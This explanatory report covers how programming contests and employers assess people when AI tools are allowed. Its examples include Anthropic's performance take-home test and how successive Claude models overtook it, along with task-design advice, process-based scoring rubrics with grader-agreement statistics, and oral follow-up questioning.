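Organisers can forbid paid tools. Ad HOC, a four-hour optimisation contest at Eindhoven University of Technology, lets each team member use one laptop. The rules of Ad HOC (2026) allow open-source software but no paid services, cloud platforms or outside computing power. They do not mention AI by name, but they seem to exclude even a free chatbot if it runs on a company's servers, and to allow a model that a contestant has downloaded. Money can still help, because a more expensive laptop can run a larger model faster.

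In the longer term, once AI is cheap enough, AtCoder may offer an official AI service with a fixed credit limit and forbid all others in both short and long contests. Everyone would then have the same model and budget, and deciding how to spend the budget would become part of the competition. A contestant might use the credit for a single long analysis or for twenty quick experiments.

The cost depends mainly on the size of the credit. Giving each of the 804 people who competed against ALE-Agent the $1,300 it used would have cost just over $1 million, while $5 credits would have cost $4,020. The smaller credit would buy far less help, which might suit a contest that wants people to do much of the thinking. But it would also make contestants more tempted to secretly use a second assistant. Even with an official service, an online contest still needs contestants to obey a ban on every other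 AI.

The table compares these arrangements with ISUCON's lack of restrictions and AtCoder's planned division.

| Arrangement | Can money buy a better model? | Can money buy more attempts? | Advantages that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions (ISUCON2026) | Yes | Yes | Months of preparation |
| Public services but no private automation (AtCoder's with-AI division) | Yes | To some extent | Services with their own improvement loops, if allowed |
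| No paid services or outside computing (Ad HOC) | Only through the laptop | Only through the laptop | Better hardware |
| One official service with fixed credit (AtCoder's longer-term idea) | No, if everyone obeys | No, if everyone obeys | Practice with AI beforehand |

Organisers can also limit how often teams get a score, instead of limiting AI. ISUCON teams could get a score only by asking the organisers to run the benchmark. The organisers ran it 37,568 times, an average of 57 runs for each of the 662 teams that completed at least one, or about one every eight and a half minutes per team. A lower limit would have made agents test fewer changes, but it would have restrained teams less if they could build their own version of the benchmark, much as NVIDIA's olympiad system generated its own test inputs.

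None of these measures makes preparation equal. laiso suspects that kawasy used a lot of paid AI and computing during three months of testing before the contest. Contestants have always been able to buy books and coaching to improve their own skills, but a better harness can do the work without the contestant present.

### Arguments for and against the format

Organisers who allow all AI use do not have to detect it, so they cannot wrongly accuse an honest entrant or let a secret user take someone's place. They lose some of this advantage if they set any limits. With two divisions, AtCoder would have to enforce one rule against nearly all AI use and another against private automation, and it can observe neither from outside. The with-AI division does let people use AI openly, so fewer may cheat in the other. But cheating there will still be worthwhile if employers and spectators value the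 human-only rating more.

Allowing agents creates other work for organisers. ISUCON received 118 questions about its rules, and some looked as if agents had written and sent them without human editing. One team sent three in about eight minutes, all introduced in the same style. They were clear and easy to answer, but whywaita sees their number as a problem for future contests. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, about an open machine-learning contest, reports that agents made experiments cheaper and helped more people take part, but made it harder to review submissions, attribute ideas and assign scores.

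Supporters can also argue that the format is realistic, since many programmers now work with agents. An employer learns little about how someone will perform with those tools from a contest that forbids them. But ISUCON's benchmark gives agents an exact score after a one-minute run, and few jobs offer anything similar. laiso thinks that having a person set the goal and a model work out how to reach it works well when success is this easy to measure, but is unsure whether it works for ordinary business software. OpenAI found Parameter Golf useful for discovering talented people, but it also examined and reproduced the record-setting entries, so its experience does not show that an employer could rely on the ranking alone.

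Other critics object that the sport itself is being lost. Mark (2026), who won the programming contest CMIMC in 2025 and 2026, describes how quickly the human part shrank. In 2025, AI wrote nearly all of Mark's code, but Mark still found the key simplification of one problem, chose the strategy and pasted timing results into a chat window. Mark felt that this was most of the meaningful work. A year later, Mark was using Claude Code and had much less of that work left to do.

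People who enjoy designing agents may find the new contest just as interesting, and separate divisions would let people enter whichever kind they prefer. It is harder to tell how many people want each kind. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts the security contest LakeCTF, reports that the organisers were surprised by how warmly players received its complete ban on AI. ISUCON allowed any use of AI and attracted 856 teams. The entrants in each contest had chosen to compete under its rules, so neither group is a fair sample of programmers. Entry figures for AtCoder's two divisions would be better evidence, because the same people would be choosing between them on the same problem.

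## Choosing tasks on which the person still changes the result

Organisers and employers who allow AI can still learn about the people using it if the task leaves those people something to add. In the simple model of joint scores, the gap between two people is proportional to the AI's failure rate, so a setter needs tasks that AI does badly and a good programmer does well. Anthropic has repeatedly had to find such tasks for the take-home test it uses to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

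### Anthropic's take-home test

Tristan Hume, who leads Anthropic's performance optimisation team, wrote the test after a Twitter post in November 2023 brought in more promising applicants than the team could interview. Over 1,000 candidates have completed it since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic, according to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026).

Each candidate receives a simulator of an imaginary chip and a program that runs correctly but slowly on it. They have to rewrite the program to run in as few clock cycles as possible. By default, Anthropic asks applicants not to use AI in take-home tests, but it allows AI in this one.

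The program moves inputs down a binary tree. In the version Anthropic later published, 256 inputs each take 16 steps. At each step, the program looks up the number stored at the input's current node, scrambles it together with the input's value, and uses the result to choose the left or right branch. An input that reaches the bottom starts again from the top. The supplied program takes 147,734 cycles, according to *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, one programmer's account of the published task. It is slow because it does roughly one thing at a time, while the chip can start up to 12 ordinary calculations, six calculations on eight numbers each, and two memory loads in a single cycle.

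Once a candidate has filled most of those slots, memory lookups limit the program's speed. The inputs need 256 × 16 = 4,096 lookups, which take at least 2,048 cycles at two per cycle. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a compiler specialist's analysis, explains how to get below that. All 256 inputs are at the top node on the first step, so one lookup is enough for all of them, and on the second step they are spread over only two nodes. The program can reuse these few values and select the right one for each input. A candidate can usefully replace more than 280 of the 512 groups of eight lookups this way, leaving fewer than 1,856 lookups, which take fewer than 928 cycles. But selecting values uses other scarce slots, so the candidate has to find the best balance among a vast number of possible programs.

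Hume wanted a task that resembled the job, gave candidates many chances to do well, and was deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish. The first aim improves validity, the second improves reliability, and the third prevents a ceiling effect. Hume avoided an AI-related task because most performance engineers had not worked on AI and could learn the specifics later. The original four-hour limit gave candidates time to understand the system and build tools for examining it, which a 50-minute interview does not.

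The top scorer in the first batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees and had few other credentials. These anecdotes are encouraging, but Anthropic cannot know how the people it turned away would have performed.

### How Claude overtook two versions

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every solution people had produced in four hours.

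When a test allows AI, anyone can score at least as well as the AI does alone. Suppose 1,000 candidates would all get different scores on their own, and the AI does better than 950 of them. If those 950 submit the AI's answer instead of their own, they tie, and the employer can rank only the top 50. A company that hires only the very best can still use such a test, and Hume could still tell the strongest candidates apart after Opus 4. But if the AI matches the best candidate, the scores no longer distinguish anyone.

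For version 2, Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. The new starter program took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth as many as the original, according to documentation of the published task on Mintlify. Hume also gave the simulated chip new features and removed its multiple cores, since Claude had already solved the multicore part. The task now depended more on clever ideas than on debugging or writing a lot of code.

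Hume also cut the time limit from four hours to two, because the longer sessions were hard to schedule and delayed hiring by weeks. This probably shortened the time the test stayed useful. People typically spend about an hour understanding the problem, so their working time fell from three hours to one, while an AI that starts work within minutes loses only about half of its time.

Version 2 lasted several months. Hume then watched a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 reach the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there because it concluded, as most people do, that it could not get past a memory bottleneck. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way past the bottleneck and continued. After two hours it had matched the best two-hour human score, from a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4 while steering it.

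### What more time and computing bought

Anthropic published the original task in January 2026 as an open challenge with no time limit. The challenge used version 2's simulated chip so that scores would be comparable. Paradigm, an investment firm, now hosts a public leaderboard for it. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* gives results for some later models, each from a single run.

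| Model | Conditions | Cycles | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Harness, many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session | 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harness, 2 hours | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harness, many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harness, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Improved harness, many hours | 1,363 | Hume |
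| GLM 5.2 | One request, 3 hours | 1,990 | Paradigm |
| GLM 5.2 | Repeated revision, 48 hours | 1,404 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One request, 3 hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
| Claude Fable 5 | One request, 4 hours | 999 | Paradigm |

The best human two-hour score was about 1,790 cycles. Opus 4.5 matched that in a casual session and did 211 cycles better when it ran in a harness for two hours. Whether a person improved on the AI's result therefore depends on which AI-alone score the employer uses for comparison.

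Extra time helped Opus 4.5 less and less. Another nine and a half hours in the harness removed only 92 cycles, or 6%. Improving the harness removed another 124, although Hume does not say how much longer that run lasted. More time can partly make up for a weaker model, since Sonnet 4.5 eventually passed the two-hour result of Opus 4.5. But even after many hours, Opus 4 did worse than Opus 4.5 did in a casual session.

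More computing does not help much when a model misses an idea. In dmytro's *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, an improvement loop built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro got down to 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3, and two more hours barely improved the result. That result and Opus 4's 2,164 are both just above the 2,048 cycles needed to perform every lookup, so neither model seems to have found a good way to avoid lookups. Hume had wanted to avoid problems that depend on a single insight, but version 2 appears to have contained one that separated the models quite sharply.

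People with unlimited time did much better than people with two hours. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* reports a score of 1,158 cycles in early February 2026, with some help from AI. That was 205 cycles fewer than Claude's best published result, but it ranked only 32nd on the public leaderboard. Fable 5 later reached 999 cycles in four hours from a single request. By then people had been publishing their methods for the task, and Fable 5 may have been trained on some of them. Its score is weaker evidence of what it can do on a task it has never seen, but it does show that an employer could no longer use the published task.

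### The two options Hume rejected

After Opus 4.5 matched the best candidates, some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume replied that Anthropic would have trouble enforcing a ban, and that people who still play a vital role at work alongside AI should be able to show it in a test. The first objection is sound for take-home tests, but an employer can enforce a ban by supervising the test. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) cites an October survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which around 70% had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. Candidates then lose the hours of undisturbed work at their own desks that Hume valued.

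The second objection is less convincing given what Hume did next. The replacement test gives candidates realistic tools but an unrealistic task. A supervised version of the original would have done the reverse, and nobody has compared how well the two predict performance at work. Also, if AI fails at a task, a person's score with AI is close to their score without it, which banning AI would have measured directly.

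Other colleagues proposed requiring candidates to substantially outperform Claude Code working alone. Hume expected this to fail because Claude works too fast. By the time a candidate understood the problem, Claude would have made many changes. The candidate would then spend the rest of the session trying to catch up, so the best strategy might be to let Claude work without intervening.

Candidates could improve on the AI's result when the AI was weaker. In two hours, the best candidate steered Claude 4 to about 1,790 cycles, 17% fewer than Opus 4 reached alone after many hours. Hume does not report a trial in which people steered Opus 4.5, so the prediction that they would fall behind is plausible but untested. Someone who is behind can still ask a useful question, as the ISUCON2026 runner-up did about an idle server. Hume's remark about the achievable cycle count also helped Claude make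 progress again, but Hume had designed the problem and knew what count was achievable, which a candidate would not know.

People now also fall behind their AI agents at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Staff respond by building tools to monitor the agents. A test in which the AI produces work faster than the candidate can read it could therefore be realistic, as long as candidates have enough time to find a way to handle it.

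A harder problem with this option is where to set the bar. AI results vary from run to run, and a candidate can run the AI several times and submit the best result. Suppose its runs average 1,600 cycles with a standard deviation of 50, and the employer requires 1,550. A single run beats that about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten runs does is 82% (1 − 0.84¹⁰), so someone with no ideas of their own would probably pass. Setting the bar at 1,450, three standard deviations better than the average, cuts the chance for ten runs to about 1%. The employer would also have to test the AI with the best harness that candidates could get, since a harness alone improved Opus 4.5's result by 211 cycles.

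Even a well-chosen bar soon becomes outdated. Hume rejected this method for the timed test but used it for the open challenge, inviting anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, the best Claude result when Opus 4.5 came out, to send Anthropic their code and a CV. According to Paradigm's figures, a person can now beat that result by sending Opus 4.8 one request and waiting three hours. To keep such a bar meaningful, an employer has to rerun the baseline whenever a new model appears, and scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

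### Why one replacement failed and another worked

Hume first tried a harder problem of the same type, taken from one of the trickier optimisations in Anthropic's own work. The program had to transpose a table of numbers, swapping its rows and columns, on a chip whose memory is divided into banks. Simultaneous requests to the same bank have to queue, so an efficient program arranges the data to avoid these conflicts.

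Opus 4.5 avoided transposing the data by rewriting the whole computation to work on the transposed table, a solution Hume had not considered. This would not have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then made progress but missed the most efficient solution, so the new test seemed ready. As a last check, Hume gave Claude a longer thinking budget, and it solved the problem.

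Hume's explanation is that engineers working on many kinds of chips have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts and written about them, so Claude had plenty of examples to learn from. Hume had worked out the solution from first principles, which made it seem more original than it was. Setters can easily make this mistake, because they know how hard a problem was for them but not how often other people have solved it.

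For his second attempt, Hume stopped trying to make the task resemble the job. He took the idea from the puzzle games of the studio Zachtronics, in which players program with very few instructions. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, each chip holds only about ten instructions and can store one or two numbers. A player who runs out of storage can use the program's current position to record a fact. For example, a program might have one copy of a loop for odd inputs and another for even ones, so the copy that is running shows whether the input is odd or even. Hume wrote puzzles for a similarly tiny instruction set and scored candidates on how few instructions they used.

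Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, which was of medium to high difficulty. Hume wrote more puzzles and confirmed that colleagues who knew them less well could still beat Claude. The test deliberately provides no debugging tools. Candidates can add a few lines that print what the program is doing, or ask an AI to build an interactive debugger in a few minutes. How much effort they choose to put into tools affects the result, so AI can still make a difference even though it can't solve the puzzles.

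According to Hume, early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of the team's most capable engineers scored higher than any candidate. Hume gives no figure for the correlation, and one engineer's score is weak evidence, especially if that engineer was used to problems of this kind.

Even the original task was not fully realistic. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* says it left out a good deal, including delays between instructions and the effects of caches (small, fast memories), but calls it an acceptable proxy for compiler work. The puzzles are even less like the work Hume says performance engineers now do: difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume found this work hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background knowledge. A high score on the puzzles shows that someone can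 reason about an unfamiliar machine, and Anthropic has to assume that this ability carries over to the job.

### Whether the puzzles still work

Anthropic does not appear to have published results on the puzzles for any model after Opus 4.5. At the end of October 2026, TechSpot still reported only that Opus 4.5 had not solved them. The improvement from 1,363 cycles to 999 on the original task suggests that the puzzles may no longer be too hard for current models, but success on a well-documented task may not carry over to an obscure one.

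Evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliar programming languages make problems harder for AI. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on the same 80 problems in common languages and in five deliberately strange ones. The top models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript but no more than 11% in the strange languages. By contrast, an entrant who relied entirely on an AI agent did well in the ICFP contest's new language, but the agent had 72 hours to read the manual and test its programs. An unfamiliar language may therefore be less of an obstacle when the AI has time to experiment.

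Puzzles of this kind are also becoming more familiar. *ISA-Bench* (2026) tests models on five programming games with small instruction sets, including Zachtronics' *TIS-100*. It checks whether programs give the right output, so a model could do well without being able to find the shortest program, which Hume's test requires. But developers can now use such games to measure and improve their models, and any gains may carry over to Hume's puzzles.

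*Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes the same problem at Elicit, a maker of AI research tools. An engineer there wrote a new take-home test, and Opus 4.5 then solved nearly all of it on the first attempt. Elicit concludes that employers should stop setting tasks just beyond what models can do, and instead design interviews around taste, communication and the ability to set priorities. Such interviews may well stay useful for longer, but a simulator can't score these skills the way it scores clock cycles, so employers have to rely on interviewers' judgement.

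### What to look for in a task

A suitable task is one where people can improve on the AI-alone score within the time limit. In early 2026, people could improve on that score by a lot in the original test if they had weeks, but not at all if they had two hours. A longer limit helps because reading the manual takes up a smaller share of the time. An employer who can't ask for four hours could send out the manual the day before and time only the work. Candidates' AI tools could read the manual early too, but they would gain far less because they read so quickly.

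Setters have to judge a problem's novelty against published work, because they misjudge it from their own experience. They can search for the idea behind the problem or ask a model to list known methods for solving it. If the list includes the right method, the problem is not new enough. A test also becomes less novel when it is reused, because candidates discuss it and some publish their solutions.

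Many independent parts reduce the role of luck. If one puzzle has a reliability of r, a test of k similar puzzles has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, an employer learns very little from one puzzle, but six give a reliability of 1.8/2.5 = 0.72, and ten give 3/3.7, about 0.81. The formula assumes that the puzzles measure the same ability and that luck on one does not affect another. If one trick solves all ten, they count as little more than one puzzle, and an AI that finds the trick solves the whole test. If the puzzles are varied, a new model is more likely to solve only a few at first, and the employer can replace those and keep the rest.

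### Checking a task before release

The transposition task seemed safe until Hume let Claude think for longer. Version 2 also seemed to leave room for people to outscore Claude, but that changed when Hume told it about a better score. A setter should therefore test a draft at several compute budgets with the strongest models candidates can get, and use them as candidates might.

| Trial | The candidate it imitates |
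|---|---|
| One request to a chatbot | Submits the first answer |
| An agent with the full time limit, run several times | Delegates everything and keeps the best result |
| The same agent, told that a better score is possible | Refuses to let the AI stop early |
| A harness with several times the time limit | Has a large budget or ignores the limit |

The number of runs also matters, as AtCoder found with Grand Contest 073. Extra runs cost little compared with an engineer's time. The whole Gemini experiment cost $9, including the part that achieved almost nothing.

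The setter then needs to try the task on testers who resemble the candidates and have not seen it before. Hume's colleagues were a reasonable first check, but they were experienced Anthropic engineers, so their success did not show that applicants could do the task. The testers should work under the real time limit with the AI tools that candidates will have. If some work without AI, the setter can see whether the tools help at all.

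The task passes if most suitable pilot participants beat the AI's best result and their scores are well spread out. Ten participants are enough for a rough answer. If all ten beat the AI, the setter can be 95% confident that at least 74% of similar people would (0.05^(1/10) = 0.74). If only six do, the task may still identify the strongest applicants, but many of the others could do better by leaving the work to the AI. The setter has to repeat the AI trials after each major model release, and should decide in advance which results would be grounds for retiring the task.

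### How contest setters test their problems

Pan and colleagues interviewed seven contest setters in mid-2025 and found that setters were already running models on draft problems, mostly easy ones, to see whether a model could solve them instantly. Setters also used AI to write test data generators, translate reference solutions into other languages and polish problem statements. None used it to come up with problems, which they saw as the creative part of the work.

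One setter also ran models on the hardest problems, to protect the pace of the contest. Contestants watch the scoreboard to decide what to attempt next. If someone using AI solves a hard problem early, others may assume it is easy and waste an hour on it. Organisers of an onsite event had the same worry when a leading company entered an unreleased model as a team. They agreed that for two hours the model would attempt only problems that people had already solved. It solved one of the 13 problems. A model like the one that solved all 12 problems at the 2025 World Finals would make such a restriction much more important.

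The setters disagreed about whether easy problems should be hard for AI to solve. Three said they would replace any problem in an easy or teaching contest that a model could solve instantly. Two others thought platform operators, not problem setters, were responsible for keeping AI out. Some setters had begun to compromise by adding a small twist to easy problems, so that they required a little reasoning instead of a standard method.

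Better models have since weakened the case for AI-proofing. An AI that can solve all five problems in an AtCoder final is unlikely to be stopped by a twist that a beginner can work out in ten minutes. A setter might still find easy problems that defeat it, but they would probably be as odd as Hume's puzzles. An employer can accept odd problems if they identify good engineers, but beginners enter these contests partly to practise standard methods, which a contest full of odd problems would no longer teach.

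## Scoring how participants work, and not only what they submit

When AI can solve every problem a setter could reasonably use, many participants will submit equally good programs. An organiser or employer can then look for differences in how participants worked. Process-based scoring grades their prompts, checks, edits and explanations, either alongside their finished programs or instead of them.

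### From a recording to a score

Scoring how participants work requires a record of that work. A full record contains every prompt and reply, every version of the code, every test run with its result, and the time of each event. It also has to link these items, because a request such as "fix this" means little without the code it refers to. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) reports that a standard format for recording programming work covers code versions and test runs but cannot record AI assistance, and that existing collections of AI conversations do not link requests to the code they refer to.

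Matching logs of AI use to submissions after a contest is unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) studied a Japanese programming contest that ran a track with AI alongside its official human-only final. In four hours, the 15 participants in the AI track made 517 submissions on 13 problems. They also handed over logs of their AI use, but the times in the logs were not always trustworthy. The researchers found the submitted code in the logs for only 71% of submissions, and for 9% they could not find the discussion of the right problem. An organiser could avoid most of these difficulties by giving participants one workspace for chatting with the AI, editing and testing.

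A grader then infers behaviour from the recorded events. Requesting each function separately suggests that a participant broke the problem down. Testing the code on their own input suggests they were checking the output, and rejecting a suggestion may mean they caught an error. The mix of typed and generated code shows what they delegated.

Prompts alone are not enough to infer how a participant worked. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) describes a 50-minute exercise in which 59 of 146 students sent the AI a single prompt. Of these, 52 submitted the AI's solution unchanged, while seven made substantial changes first. A scorer who saw only the prompts could not have distinguished the two groups. *What the submission does not show* (2026), which analyses 59 chat logs from mathematics students, adds that a prompt does not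 record the student's goal, how they judged the last reply, or their reasoning between prompts.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) collected ten experienced developers' prompts, screen recordings, and explanations afterwards. They counted developers' requests for the agent to run a test separately from tests the developers ran themselves. In their small sample, the groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves.

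### A worked rubric

A rubric converts the inferred behaviours into points. This one has four behaviours, each worth up to two points.

| Behaviour | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking down the problem | Gives the AI the whole task at once | Splits the task into parts | Splits the task and says what each part must do |
| Checking output | Runs no tests, or only asks the AI to check | Runs the supplied examples | Works out the right answer to a new case, then tests it |
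| Correcting errors | Leaves errors for the AI to find | Tells the AI that a result is wrong | Identifies what is wrong and confirms the fix |
| Deciding what to delegate | Gives no reason | Gives a general reason, such as saving time | Gives a reason specific to the task |

Suppose the task is to read a list of room bookings and report the largest number of rooms in use at once. Everyone starts from the same AI-written draft, which goes through the start and end times in order, adding one at each start and subtracting one at each end. The setter has left one fault in it. When one booking ends just as another starts, the draft adds before it subtracts, so it counts one room too many. The fault is planted so that everyone has something to catch, since a participant whose AI happened to make no mistakes could not otherwise score on the third behaviour.

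Theo gives the task and the draft to an agent, which finds the fault, fixes it and tests the result. After four minutes, he submits the program without reading it. When asked why he delegated everything, he says it was faster.

Mina asks the AI to write the part that reads the bookings, then turns to the counting. She tests the program with two bookings, 9 to 10 and 10 to 11, which need only one room, but it outputs two. She tells the AI to process ends before starts when the times are equal, and runs her test again. She explains that she let the AI write the input code because the supplied examples would expose any mistake there. After 25 minutes, she submits the same program as Theo.

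Mina gets one point for splitting the task and two for each of the other behaviours, or 7 out of 8. Theo gets one point, for his general reason. If the program and the process each count for half of a mark out of 100, Mina gets 50 + 50 × 7/8, or about 94, and Theo gets 50 + 50 × 1/8, or about 56, although an online judge would have given them the same result.

The 38-mark gap reflects what Mina and Theo did, which may differ from what they can do. Theo may be unable to find the fault, or he may be an expert who saw no reason to look for it.

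### Measuring whether graders agree

A process score is of little use if it depends on who grades it. In the example, one rubric point is worth 6.25 marks, so two graders who differ by one point on each of two behaviours could give the same participant scores 12.5 marks apart.

Organizers usually check whether scoring is consistent by having two people grade the same recordings independently. For example, both graders might review 100 recordings and decide whether each participant tested a new case of their own.

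| | Grader B: yes | Grader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Grader A: no | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 recordings, but they would agree on some even if they were guessing. Grader A says yes 60% of the time and grader B 50%, so by chance they would both say yes on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of recordings and both say no on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

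κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

High raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all participants behave the same way. If each grader says yes for 90 of the 100 participants, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they agree on 90 participants, kappa is then only (0.9 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. For scores from 0 to 2, a weighted kappa treats a one-point difference as less serious than a two-point difference.

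Graders can agree closely on what a prompt contains. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 for sorting programming students' requests by type. Judging how well someone worked seems to be harder, at least for AI graders. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), an AI and three people scored 60 sequences of prompts. The AI's weighted kappa with each person was between 0.44 and 0.74 for how clearly the user stated a goal, but only between 0.36 and 0.48 for how well the user broke down the task. The lower agreement matters because breaking down a task is one of the behaviours an employer would most want to score. However, these users were not programming, and 60 sequences are too few to estimate the kappas precisely.

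Qiao and colleagues had three AI models grade the developers' explanations. They rewrote the rubric until the models' agreement passed 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of graders. The final values were 0.88 for explanations of the process and 0.81 for explanations of the solution. The researchers had refined the rubric on the same answers, so agreement might be lower on new ones. Models may also make the same mistakes about what counts as a good explanation.

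An organiser can make an AI grader's decisions easier to check by requiring evidence for each one. *Principal Trait Analysis* gives an AI the prompts from a coding session and asks it to list up to five observations about the user, each with a quotation of at most 15 words. A human reviewer can look up the quotation instead of rereading the whole session. A separate instruction has the AI score one behaviour at a time.

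### What prompt logs, keystrokes and AI graders show about skill

Graders may agree on a score that doesn't measure programming ability, so researchers also compare process measures with other results. Thorgeirsson and colleagues' Zurich study of vibe coding found the clearest correlation. An expert graded students' prompts for coherence, suitable complexity and clear instructions, without seeing the finished applications or the students' test results. Prompt quality correlated with application quality at 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the computer science test, and accounted for about 23% of the variation in application quality (0.48²).

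But an organiser who has graded the applications already knows how good they are. The prompt score is worth collecting only if it predicts something more, such as how well the same students do on a later project. The study did not test this. Also, only one grader scored the prompts, so we don't know whether a second would have given similar scores.

Other differences between strong and weak students' prompts are small. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) compared the AI conversations of top and bottom performers on a programming assignment. The top group was more likely to explore further after the AI gave an example, but the difference was 0.098 on the study's measure of how often one step followed another. This may be useful to a teacher, but it is too small to judge one applicant by.

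Keystroke records have mostly helped to identify students who need support. *Predicting Struggling Students in CS1 Programming Using Keystroke-Level Editing Features* (2026) describes an earlier model, trained on six semesters of course data, that ranked a struggling student as more at risk than another student 89% of the time. Most of the model's accuracy came from grades and submission records, and the keystroke data added very little. Another study grouped 57 graduate students by snapshots of their code taken every 20 seconds, and the groups differed in exam performance. That study was small, and the students worked in a monitored classroom.

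AI makes keystroke logs harder to interpret. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) counted any edit that inserted more than two characters as a paste. This includes code copied from a chatbot and suggestions accepted in the editor, but it would also include a student's own code that they moved.

Amin and colleagues tested AI graders on the contest submissions. Four models read each problem and program and estimated the probability that the online judge had accepted the program. They also scored its method and robustness from 1 to 5, and these scores could be used to give partial credit to a program that nearly worked. Gemini gave an accepted program a higher probability than a rejected one 77% of the time, and Claude did so 70% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers added single faults to accepted programs, Claude was clearly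 better than Gemini at distinguishing the faults from harmless edits. An organiser therefore has to test an AI grader on the specific judgement it will make.

The same study gives a reason not to reward activity for its own sake. Of the problems they tried, participants solved 60% on the first attempt and 84% within ten. But how much they changed their code between attempts did not correlate with the AI graders' ratings of how much it had improved. Those graders were far from accurate, which would hide a weak relationship. Still, these data don't support giving points for large revisions.

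### Asking the author to explain or change the program

In the simplest form of process-based scoring, an examiner picks an important part of the submitted program and asks the participant to explain how it works or to change it on the spot. This requires no recording. When the rules allow AI, the examiner only needs to determine whether the participant understands the code well enough to be responsible for it, not who wrote it.

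In *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, Brian Jenney describes interviews at an AI start-up where candidates could use any AI assistant. One candidate had a correct solution but could not say what its first line did. Jenney reports that around 20% of candidates could not explain their own working solutions. This is one practitioner's estimate. He does not say how many candidates there were, and his company trains people for such interviews.

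Qiao and colleagues found a similar gap under controlled conditions. Developers in their study used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. One developer's code passed 112 of the 136 tests, but the developer scored zero for understanding and admitted, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but explained the work well. Each of the other eight scored above the group's median on both measures or on neither, so test results and understanding usually went together.

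Their rubric for explaining a solution could also serve in an interview:

| Points | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about how the solution works |
| 1 | A wrong account of a central mechanism |
| 2 | An important error or omission, or only minor parts of the change |
| 3 | A correct account of the central mechanism, with limited detail |
| 4 | A correct and specific account of several mechanisms, covering much of the change |

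Graders compare the answer with the code the participant submitted, so a textbook description of how such a program should work does not earn full marks.

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2026 workshop where about 70 computing teachers compared methods. Some had seen students do well in oral exams by studying AI-written code that they could not have written themselves. The teachers therefore recommended asking students to extend their code or handle a new requirement during the exam.

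In the booking example, an examiner might ask Theo to allow ten minutes for cleaning after every booking. The solution is to add ten minutes to each end time before sorting the times. If Theo makes this change and explains why it works, his process score of 1 out of 8 was much too low. If he cannot, the examiner has found a weakness that was not visible in his correct program. One interviewer at Microsoft told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer about a similar test of whether candidates can extend existing logic.

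These tests need far less equipment than screen recording but a lot of staff time. One teacher at the workshop said that students who had done their own work found the relevant code within 30 seconds, while others spent the full ten minutes searching for it. At ten minutes each, testing 200 people would take more than 33 hours. In a software course of that size, 10 to 15 teaching assistants shared the interviews after attending the first round together to agree on standards. Questions also leak once the first group has answered them, though examiners can partly prevent this by asking about each person's own code.

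### Applicants to Google Summer of Code

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software with volunteer mentors. Its selection process relies on submitted work, and reviewers have to infer how applicants produced it. Applicants usually write a project proposal, and many first complete a small task for the organisation they want to join. Mentors used to treat both as evidence of ability.

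*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 194 replies on the mentors' private mailing list and interviews with 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026. One mentor received proposals that still contained the chatbot's opening line, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant did not know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Asking questions in writing did not always help. One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got back an AI-generated answer.

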